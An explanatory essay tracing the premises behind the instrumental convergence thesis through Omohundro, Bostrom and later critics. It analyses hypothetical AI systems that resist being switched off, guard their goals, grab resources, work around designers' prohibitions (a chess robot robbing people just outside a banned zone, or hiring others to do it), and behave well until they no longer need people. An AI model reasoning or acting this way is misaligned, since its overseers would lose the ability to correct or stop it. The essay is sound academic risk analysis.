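# How the premises behind instrumental convergence became explicit, from 2008 to the 2020s

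## What does the instrumental convergence thesis claim, and what does it need to assume?

The instrumental convergence thesis claims that goal-directed systems, and advanced AI in particular, would find many of the same means useful even if their final goals were very different. These means include survival, resources and power, and many such systems are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued for much the same conclusion in 2008, beginning with a chess-playing robot. The thesis now underlies one of the main arguments that AI could someday take control of the world away from people, and philosophers disagree about how strongly it supports that argument. Part of the disagreement concerns premises that the early authors did not state.

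### The basic terms

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses *agent* in a rough sense to mean a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A woman who wants to see her sister in New York, checks the fares and buys a flight is an agent in this sense. Seeing her sister is her *final goal*, which she pursues for its own sake, and buying the ticket is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues only because it helps her see her sister.

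Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), also uses the example of plane tickets. People buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else, and they don't need to want tickets for their own sake. Similarly, the thesis can apply to a machine that has no survival instinct. Even a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats.

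Much of the literature describes goals with numbers. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will follow from an act, it can multiply each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and add up the results. The sum is the act's *expected utility*:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values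 are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it. The strength of an agent's preferences therefore matters as well as their order, and this becomes important when getting something useful, such as power, requires giving something up.

An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks an act with the highest expected utility. Tarsney assumes agents of this kind and admits that the assumption is substantive, though it concerns how well the agent chooses means, not what it wants.

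In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses *power* to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals in a given environment. Money, for example, counts as power in a city full of shops but not on a desert island, where a boat does. The thesis becomes too easy to establish if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, because power is then useful by definition. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that the same is true of birthday candles that can be had without giving anything up, yet nobody infers that AI systems will hoard them.

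### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom paired the convergence thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make paperclips.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses the example of aliens who credibly promise a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A machine could do the same reasoning without being paid, simply because its goal is to make paperclips. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that at least one possible machine design works this way. The strong form adds that the machine need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings, because pursuing paperclips is no harder for it than working out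 how to make them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might plan superbly, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

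*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects to the narrow meaning of "intelligence" because working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence too. An agent with that ability could disagree with the goals its designers gave it. Arbital's reply to definitions of this sort is that withholding the word "intelligent" from a paperclip maximiser doesn't change what the machine can do. This seems right as a defence of the orthogonality thesis to the extent that the thesis concerns behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection as a proposal about what people should build.

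*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on biological grounds that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence already includes values. Bostrom had conceded much of this. He expected evolved aliens to have motives related to food, injury, predators or offspring, and denied only that an artificial mind must share them.

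The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. The history of organisms bears more on which minds are likely, and the thesis claims little about that. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. Gallow mentions, then sets aside, the related worry that a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting some random thing.

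Taken alone, the orthogonality thesis makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict, because it implies that the machine could have any goal. Bostrom gives three possible ways to predict it. First, if the designers succeed in building in a goal, the machine will pursue that goal. Second, if engineers copy the machine from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Both of these require knowledge about the particular system. The third, the convergence thesis, is for cases where nobody has that knowledge, since it relies only on reasons that would arise for a wide range of goals.

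Arbital illustrates the inference with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller cannot tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but the structure looks like a means to some end because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with nearly any project. The convergence thesis is the same inference in the other direction, from an intelligent agent with an unknown purpose to the means it will probably want. This is a default with exceptions, since an alien whose goal was to make paperclips without superconductors would not lay such cables.

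### Five kinds of assumption

A forecast that AI will seek a dangerous amount of power requires assumptions about the agent, its goals, its situation, whether it will pursue power if power is useful to it, and how much it will seek. A program that only sorts a list of names alphabetically can illustrate how these assumptions differ.

More memory would let this program handle longer lists, but it will never try to get more, because it has no representation of memory, itself, or what having more memory would lead to. The thesis must therefore also assume that the agent plans competently, meaning that it uses a model of the world to choose actions for their expected consequences. Carlsmith rules out thermostats for this reason. He counts AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a planner, but its model of the world covers only the board, so its plans cannot involve power over people. Gallow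 asks why even very capable software must have desires, when so much existing technology does its job without them, except in a loose sense.

If we replace the program with a planner that understands computers and people as well as any engineer does, and its final goal is to have this one list in order as soon as possible, it will sort the list. Seizing a data centre first would only delay the sorting. In a similar example from Gallow, a machine whose sole aim is to bring someone a quart of milk quickly would be irrational to stop and hoard resources. The thesis therefore needs to assume that an agent's goals reach some way into the future and that the agent cannot satisfy them easily.

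An agent with an easily satisfied goal may still seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to become slightly more certain of the total, and acquire resources for further checks, as long as no other action had higher expected utility. The list-sorting planner could do the same with its list. Arbital allows a narrower exception, for agents whose goals need only bounded space, time and effort and whose design also penalises large effects on the world.

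Suppose next that the planner's goal is to keep a growing archive in order for centuries, and that it runs on a sealed computer with no network and nobody to persuade. Extra hardware would help, but the planner can't get any. The assumption about situation is that the agent can gain power, and that the power is worth what the agent must risk or give up for it. Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but that it makes little sense for most of them to spend their lives trying to start a billion-dollar company. Tarsney similarly expects convergence to be a better guide to AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than to agents in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and means giving up such things as a quiet life.

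Even with access to a network where extra computing is cheap and its owner's credit card is on file, the planner may buy nothing if it also has the goal of never spending money without permission. The thesis therefore needs a further assumption that links something being useful to an agent with the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

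The step can fail even for an agent with no scruples. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 ticket, which is a poor choice if someone else is selling one for $400. To show that an agent will choose a means, one has to show that it is better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing.

Finally, if the planner has no concern for permission, it rents a second server. It has acquired resources for instrumental reasons, as we would expect from the thesis, and nobody is in danger. A forecast of catastrophe must also assume that agents will keep seeking power until they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a pursuit of money, but very few people want to rule the world.

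Bostrom gave a reason to expect extreme resource acquisition. If a superintelligent machine had no rivals and could send out self-copying space probes, each acquisition would take less effort than the last, so even slight benefits could justify continuing indefinitely. The argument is serious, but it depends on those circumstances and on the machine having goals that more resources always advance a little.

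### Why unstated assumptions matter

The example stated every change explicitly, but arguments about real AI systems often don't, which leaves critics with nothing definite to test. Suppose a defender writes only that power is useful for almost any goal. A critic offers the milk-fetching machine as a counterexample, the defender replies that he meant longer-lasting goals, and neither learns anything about actual systems. If the defender had written that a certain training method produces goals extending over months or years, researchers could test that claim.

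Thorstad notes that many authors have thought the argument needs few substantive assumptions about artificial agents. His own objections lead him to think it needs more, about a system's architecture, capacity to learn and training environment. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument also requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and asks whether existing accounts, such as those based on probability, can support its conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

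Knowing the premises helps engineers decide what to change in a system's design. If the prediction that AI seeks power by default depends on open-ended goals, an engineer can try to build a system with a bounded task, and if it depends on power being easy to get, she can restrict what the system has access to. Reassuring arguments should make their premises explicit too. Arbital advises anyone whose safety plan relies on the best way of making paperclips involving no extra resources to "clearly flag this as a load-bearing assumption".

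## What did Omohundro's 2008 argument assume about the machines it described?

Omohundro stated some of his assumptions openly. Others are implicit in his main example, a chess-playing robot, and are easy to miss because the robot seems harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He summarized the argument that March in a ten-minute talk in Memphis, and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He told the audience that, without very careful design, a chess robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

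### From playing chess to redesigning itself

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. The definition doesn't depend on what the goal is, or on whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The robot then becomes powerful enough to change its own software and hardware. Omohundro singles out this kind of action because it affects everything the robot does afterwards. If the robot spends a day rewriting its search so that it examines twice as many positions per second, it will play better in every later game. A robot that can foresee this has a strong reason to improve itself. (The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes that conclusion: Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.)

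Self-modification is also risky for the robot, because a mistake that altered its goal would affect every later game. It would therefore study itself closely before changing anything. It would also want a clear statement of its goal, which its builders may have left implicit in an algorithm. Omohundro argued that if the robot can model the future effects of its actions, it will realise that later versions of itself will also make changes, and that those changes can serve its present goal only if the goal is clear.

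A clear goal also has to include a way to resolve conflicts between aims. Suppose the builders want the robot to play checkers as well as chess. It needs a way to weigh one game against the other, which a utility function provides. If a win at chess is worth 3 and a win at checkers 1, the robot should give up a chess win only for more than three checkers wins. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write down their preferences as utility functions and try to act like economists' ideal rational agents.

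### Three cities at a dollar a swap

He expected this because a system whose preferences don't fit a utility function can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. The simplest case is a circular preference. In the talk, a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy, and adding a fee makes the loss easy to count.

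Suppose the chess robot prefers playing in New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $1 to move to a city it prefers. It starts in Chicago with $300. A travel agent sells it a move to New York, then one to Memphis, then one back to Chicago, where it now has $297. After 100 rounds it is in Chicago with no money, although it preferred the result of every trade.

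No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy

$$U(\text{Memphis}) > U(\text{New York}) > U(\text{Chicago}) > U(\text{Memphis})$$

and Memphis would then have a higher number than itself. If the robot drops its preference for Chicago over Memphis and ranks Memphis first instead, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 fit. The travel agent can then get at most $2 from it, and the robot ends up in the city it likes best.

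This gives the robot a ranking, but expected utility also requires it to handle uncertainty consistently. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, adds bets with known probabilities, as on a roulette wheel, and bets where people must estimate the probabilities themselves, as at a horse race. Suppose the robot is 60% confident that a horse will win and also 60% confident that it won't. It would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if the horse loses. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Omohundro relied on a theorem that an agent with none of these weaknesses must behave as if it maximises expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

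Earlier proofs of such theorems began with axioms that a rational agent supposedly had to accept. Omohundro conceded that an AI system that had developed in some complicated way might not obey them. He thought it was a stronger argument that the system would lose something by disobeying them.

He also gave a reason why machines would go further than animals in removing these weaknesses. When he was younger, a bird mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival. It flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit only if the species had lived among such bumpers. A self-improving system could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all. In Memphis, he added the condition that removing them not take too many resources.

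The travel agent can ruin the robot only if she exists and the robot keeps accepting her offers without noticing where they lead. A robot that refuses to repeat the circuit has lost $3 and still has its circular preferences. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, make a similar point about people, who fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't generally lose money repeatedly through blatant exploitation. They add that a system might have good reason to fear becoming an expected-utility maximiser, since it could permanently lose any value it failed to include in its utility function. They consider the case for becoming more rational strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit any weakness. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a later argument of this type that Omohundro's work inspired. Other critics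 ask whether, even if machines become rational, we could infer anything about their goals from that.

### What the rational robot protects

Suppose the robot now maximises the expected amount of good chess. It will protect its utility function, because a future self that valued something else would play less chess. It will protect itself, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because it can use them to play more or better chess. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

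Omohundro was explicit that a chess robot's goal leads it to play chess only if the goal concerns real games. The robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and simply increase the number. Omohundro compared this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. He proposed defining utility by what happens in the world, so that a false count would add no utility.

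He also allowed three exceptions to the claim that systems will preserve their utility functions, all of which arise because a machine has to store its utility function physically. The oddest is a machine whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function is zero. Such a machine does best by overwriting the function, but he doubted that anyone would want to build it. In another, a machine that is very short of storage might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use.

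He credited the third exception to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. Suppose a rival can steal 10 hours of the robot's computing time, and retaliating would use up 15 more of the robot's hours and 20 of the rival's. After a theft, retaliating would only leave the robot less time for chess, so it won't retaliate, and a rival who knows this will steal. If the robot first adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and shows the rival the change, the rival can expect to lose 20 hours by stealing 10. The rival then has reason not to steal, and the robot serves its original goal by keeping those 10 hours for chess.

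Omohundro called these cases odd, but his later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives more ordinary ones. A very poor system might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals. A criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid imprisonment. By the same reasoning, a chess robot that would otherwise be scrapped should agree to care about checkers too. Goal preservation is an instrumental goal like the others, so an agent will give it up if changing its goals would better serve the ones it has now.

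### What he stated and what the example supplied

Omohundro claimed that his argument covered almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference in Memphis where he presented it. The phrase "sufficiently powerful" covers several abilities, and a system could have some without the others. The chess-playing robot in his example must be able to predict the effects of its actions, understand its own workings, and get access to its own code and to the world outside the game.

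The other stated condition is that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2007 Omohundro explained that a system doesn't have to follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, although holding back has an economic cost. But he thought simple countermeasures would fail. If programmers blocked the robot's access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they made it feel sick at the thought of changing its code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden computing.

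He made the same point with an example about a cash machine in a 2012 article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. Suppose the robot has found that money buys chess books and computing time, and plans to rob people as they withdraw cash. Its designers give it a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people just outside that distance. They teach it that taking things by force is wrong, so it hires someone else to commit the robberies.

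These examples work because the robot has one simple goal, so each prohibition is only an obstacle to playing more chess. Omohundro's general statement of the argument doesn't mention this condition. A robot that also cared about the person withdrawing cash would have no reason to look for the loophole, and Omohundro himself recommended building in compassion and altruism from the start. Armstrong and his co-authors list relatively simple goals among Omohundro's hidden assumptions. They note that many people turn down high-powered careers or make no effort to become more rational, so either AI systems would have different motives from these people, or the same people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent. They consider the assumption fairly reasonable for AI, because most goals proposed for it are much simpler than human morality.

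The robot also has *an open field of action*. It can reach the internet, banks and workshops, although nothing about chess requires this.

The prediction of theft also assumes that the robot has *no better alternative to taking*. More computing time would help its chess, but it could rent that time with prize money or ask its owner for it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of aggression depends on how its expected utility compares with that of cooperation. For example, the robot might play 60 million games over its lifetime if it cooperates with people, 100 million if it attacks them and wins, and none if it attacks and loses. It should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Shulman concluded that the drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity, because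 such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try.

Armstrong and his co-authors distinguish two claims that Omohundro treated as one. The weaker claim is that an AI of a generic design *could* develop these drives, and they think his paper gives strong evidence for it. The stronger claim is that such an AI very likely *would* develop them, which requires extra assumptions of the kind just described. They also suggest reading the argument as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. A designer could then explain how a particular system differs from the model and whether the difference makes it safer. The argument is more convincing as a model than as a forecast about almost every AI system.

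### What the other versions make explicit

The earlier paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In his talk on that paper, Omohundro said they arise in an agent "if its goals are improved by having more resources", a condition that is easy to overlook in the later versions. He also said that a chess machine would want to build a spaceship because space is where the resources are, especially if it had a very long time horizon. The time horizon matters because a robot that cares only about tonight's tournament has no use for resources it would take longer to reach.

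His 2012 restatement, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, argues in more detail that almost every goal needs some computation or physical action, and so needs resources. More resources never make a system worse off, since it can leave any excess unused. This claim is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that more resources always help. A robot that already has all the computing power it can use loses nothing by having a second data centre, but it has no reason to buy one or take risks to get it.

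In the restatement, Omohundro also acknowledged that full rationality usually requires too much computation. To choose perfectly, a system would have to work through every sequence of actions and every possible result, and the number of these grows exponentially with the length of the plan. He therefore described how the best design changes with the computing power available. With very little, it may simply react to what it senses. With more, it learns, then plans using a model of the world, and eventually redesigns itself. He argued that the drives apply almost as strongly to limited systems, and gave the example of insects that expertly avoid predators even though their behaviour is pre-programmed.

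Insects show that a creature can protect itself without being rational. An insect flees because its ancestors that fled left more offspring, not because it works out that it must survive to reproduce. If a limited machine also tends to protect itself, the tendency may likewise come from the process that shaped the machine, and would then depend on what that process favoured. The 2008 argument doesn't cover this case, because its robot reasons its way to self-protection.

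The 2012 article also describes how designers might counteract a drive. They could make a system place a low value on using resources outside a fixed pool, place a high value on shutting itself down gracefully in specified circumstances, and require human approval for any change to itself. Omohundro expected such systems to be less powerful than unrestricted ones, but thought they could help people design safer successors.

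In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote each drive as an "if... then" sentence about chess, which makes most of the conditions explicit. The last column of this table adds a case in which the condition fails.

| What the robot should seek | Omohundro's condition | A robot that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| To stay switched on | Being off means no chess | Its goal includes a copy's games, and a copy is ready to take over |
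| More resources | They help it play better | It already has all the computing power it can use |
| To keep its goal | A new goal means less chess | Its owner will scrap it unless it also learns checkers |
| Copies of itself | They mean more chess | Only its own games count |
| Better algorithms | They improve its play | It already plays perfectly |

Omohundro said that the same logic applies to "almost any simple goal", apart from "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off. This wording adds "simple" to the claim. The 2016 sentences also describe what the robot *should* do, given its goal, while the 2008 talk predicted what it *will* do. The step from "should" to "will" assumes that the robot works out what serves its goal and then acts on it.

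### Two early objections

In a 2018 blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a member of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project argued that a chess program could never behave as Omohundro feared. Its programmers define its goal relative to a search space, the set of possibilities it can consider, and that space contains only chess. Extra computing power lets the program look further ahead in chess. Stealing a computer isn't a chess move, so the goal of winning gives the program no reason to do it or avoid it.

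According to the post, it begs the question to respond that a program's search space might include actions outside the game. It would be unsurprising if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants killed its opponent after people taught it chess.

The best reply is that Omohundro's robot was more like the drone, because his definition of an intelligent system requires it to act in the world, which excludes an ordinary chess program. The objection does succeed against his claim that the argument covers any sufficiently powerful design, since a chess program with a billion times the computing power still only outputs chess moves. (Carlsmith's later conditions exclude AlphaGo for a similar reason.) But even by the post's account, a system with a wide search space could find the tactics Omohundro described. Many useful machines need such a search space, including assistants that book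 flights or repair software.

The AI researcher Mark Waser objected to the prediction that AI systems would behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence* (2009), he restated his 2008 argument that ethical behaviour is an attractor for goal-driven systems, a state they tend to move towards as they become more intelligent. His evidence was humans, who in his view are basically moral and behave badly only through failures of foresight and intelligence. He argued that a chess robot with enough foresight would realise that people will soon come to destroy it if it robs banks, but may help it if it cooperates.

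According to Waser's *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), Fox and Shulman replied in 2010 by asking what would happen if the AI were too powerful for humans to threaten. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) makes the reply more precise with a mathematical model in which rational agents trade and cooperate only when this gains them more than taking resources by force.

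Waser answered that many diverse beings do better together than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually be the stronger drive whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he conceded that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he wanted designers to give machines moral emotions that the machines could not modify. In practice, this proposal is close to Omohundro's advice to counteract the drives explicitly.

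Waser's argument is strongest while the robot depends on people and they can still stop it, which is also when theft is least likely to be its best option. The argument is less reassuring about what happens later, because a robot with the foresight Waser describes could also see that it might one day no longer need people's help. It could behave well until then to serve its chess goal.

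## What did Bostrom's "wide range of final goals and situations" change?

Omohundro made a prediction about almost every sufficiently powerful AI system and dealt with the exceptions afterwards. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom put the limits into the claim itself, saying that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also explained when an agent would have reason to want each of these means. This makes his version easier to defend than Omohundro's, and easier to check against a particular machine. But he never said how wide the ranges are, and elsewhere in the paper he worded the claim more strongly.

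### The wording of the thesis

The formal statement begins by claiming that such means exist: "Several instrumental values can be identified". Bostrom proposes survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Because he claims only that there are several, a critic who shows that better technology is often not worth the resources it takes has removed one example without refuting the thesis. Power isn't on the list, and Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit role in Omohundro's 2008 paper or in Bostrom's, although later writers made it central.

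Bostrom calls these means convergent because having them would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". The phrase fits a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't, such as delivering a parcel by noon, but fits less well with making as many paperclips as possible, since there is always a larger number. For goals like that, the natural reading is that having the means raises the agent's expected utility.

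Bostrom's wording also leaves open how the range of goals combines with the range of situations, which affects what engineers can predict about a particular machine. With 100 possible goals and 100 possible situations, there are 10,000 pairs. Money might help with every goal in half of the situations, or with half of the goals in every situation. Either way, it helps in 5,000 pairs. If engineers know which situation a machine will be in but consider all 100 goals equally likely, they can tell in the first case whether money will help the machine, but in the second they can only say that it has a 50% chance of helping.

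The two ranges also make the thesis harder to prove. Tarsney argues that a result can give the thesis only limited support if it depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment.

In the final clause, which begins with "implying", Bostrom goes from a claim about what would help agents to a claim about what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad later named these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.

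Just before the formal statement, Bostrom puts the idea more strongly, saying that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue these instrumental goals because they help to achieve "almost any final goal". In the abstract, he leaves out "likely" and writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". These claims differ a good deal. For example, if resources are worth pursuing for 40 very different goals out of 100, they are useful for a wide range of goals, but not for almost all of them.

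Readers have often taken up the stronger version. Thorstad quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who attribute to Bostrom a formulation with "almost any final goal". The legal scholar John Danaher went further in a July 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He quoted the careful wording from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), then restated it as the rule that a means that helps an agent whatever its final goals are is likely to be a sub-goal of "all agents". This mistake is easy to make because of how Bostrom worded his own introductory sentence.

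Bostrom also dropped Omohundro's word "drive". He concedes in a footnote that it is short and evocative, but he thinks it wrongly suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. His example is filing a tax return. Many people have a reason to file, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. The example also shows how much a convergent goal can depend on circumstances, since a woman who moves to a country with no income tax may lose her reason to file even though her other aims haven't changed.

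### When an agent would want each of these things

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" can often make success more likely by surviving to act later. He concludes that, in a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents that don't value survival for its own sake would care about it "to some degree". He considers keeping one's final goals more fundamental than survival, because a program's copies can carry on its work.

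An agent has reason to keep its goal so that its future self will keep working towards it, but Bostrom lists four factors that could give it reason to change that goal. Suppose a bridge-designing machine wants a supplier to deliver steel on credit. If the supplier can inspect the machine's goals, the machine may be able to get the steel only by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises. The supplier might also care about the machine's goals for their own sake and refuse to deal with it until they change. The machine's existing goals might include being motivated by compassion. Finally, the machine might delete a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and is very unlikely to affect any decision, as Omohundro had also suggested.

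Danaher found the promise-keeping case odd because he expected the machine to keep its old goals and only pretend to have the new ones. The objection holds if outsiders can see only the machine's behaviour. But Bostrom's case requires that others can verify the change, and a supplier who can read the machine's goals will find the old ones too. Danaher's other worry is harder to answer. Bostrom's argument that AI could be disastrous seems to assume stable final goals, so it is weaker if machines would readily trade their goals away.

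Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals for instrumental reasons. An agent that drops a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but it no longer has that goal. They argue that the agent therefore never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This argument is weaker against an expected-utility maximiser, which judges a change of goal by the goal it has when it decides. If its goal is more bridges and it predicts that a new goal would lead to fewer, it will reject the new goal, just as it would reject any other act that led to fewer bridges.

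Better thinking usually helps an agent as well, but it takes time, effort and storage. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom also demands less consistency than Omohundro does. He argues that an agent that doesn't expect to meet cunning bookmakers, or that never bets, has little to lose from some inconsistent beliefs and can save itself the effort of correcting them.

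Bostrom predicts that an agent will place a very high value on improving its own mind only in the special case where its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, with enough of a lead to shape the future as it prefers. A tutoring program whose goal is for one pupil to pass one exam, and which has a thousand equally capable competitors, meets neither condition.

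Competition also affects the value of technology. Bostrom mentions the Luddites, hand-loom weavers who may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose more efficient mechanised looms, since they expected to lose their livelihoods. A *singleton*, Bostrom's term for an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, would have reason to perfect whatever technologies helped it shape the world. But Bostrom notes that it might foresee no use for a technology, decide that it would take too many resources, have a final value that rules it out, or have made a binding commitment not to develop it. A world government unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels.

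### Cheap expansion and rivals

Bostrom argues that self-copying space probes could make it worthwhile for an agent to acquire resources without limit, but he assumes that the agent is a singleton and that expansion takes few resources. Such an agent might have reason to expand even if it cared only about its home planet, because it could use distant resources to calculate better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it.

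Bostrom considers whether impatience would eventually end the expansion, since many agents give less weight to a benefit the later it comes. He answers in a footnote that such an agent would also give less weight to later costs, so the comparison between costs and benefits would stay about the same.

Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources at launch and brings in 3 units a century later. If the agent halves the weight of anything for each century of delay, the return is worth 1.5 units at launch, and a probe is worth sending however late the launch. If the agent halves the weight every 50 years, the return is worth only 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 units, and no probe is ever worth sending. So impatience gives an agent no reason to stop expanding if expansion was worthwhile to begin with, but it can keep the agent from starting. Bostrom accepts this in another footnote, where he includes a very high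 discount rate among a singleton's possible reasons not to invest.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources will cost a superintelligence much less than it costs people. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the suggestion assumes something about the agent's desires. A singleton that wanted other planets to stay untouched would count sending a probe to one as a cost, even if the probe used little fuel.

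If there is no singleton, the argument is much less certain. Bostrom says agents without easy ways to expand, or in competition with others of similar power, may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. He adds that a superintelligence unsure whether others like it exist would face strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully comprehend", and that these may qualify his examples in important ways. This is a large concession because it covers any world in which several groups develop superintelligent machines at about the same time.

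### Thirty-two paperclips

In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could, under some conditions, keep acquiring resources without limit to check its work.

Let success have a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. After making the paperclips, the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Suppose that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. One check raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, and another raises it to 0.9999. In general, check number $n$ increases expected utility by

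$$0.009 \times 0.1^{\,n-1}$$

The gain becomes ten times smaller with each check but never reaches zero. An agent that loses nothing by checking will therefore check forever and acquire whatever resources the checks require.

If each check also has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a paperclip beyond repair, the agent stops after four checks. The fourth check adds 0.000009, which is more than the 0.000001 risk, but the fifth adds only 0.0000009, which is less.

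Bostrom states this condition openly, writing that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Even an agent that cares only about paperclips could face such a cost. If it took over a power station to run more checks, people might switch it off and melt down its paperclips, and a tiny chance of that would outweigh the benefit of a fifth check. The example therefore works best for an agent that nobody can stop, which is close to Bostrom's singleton.

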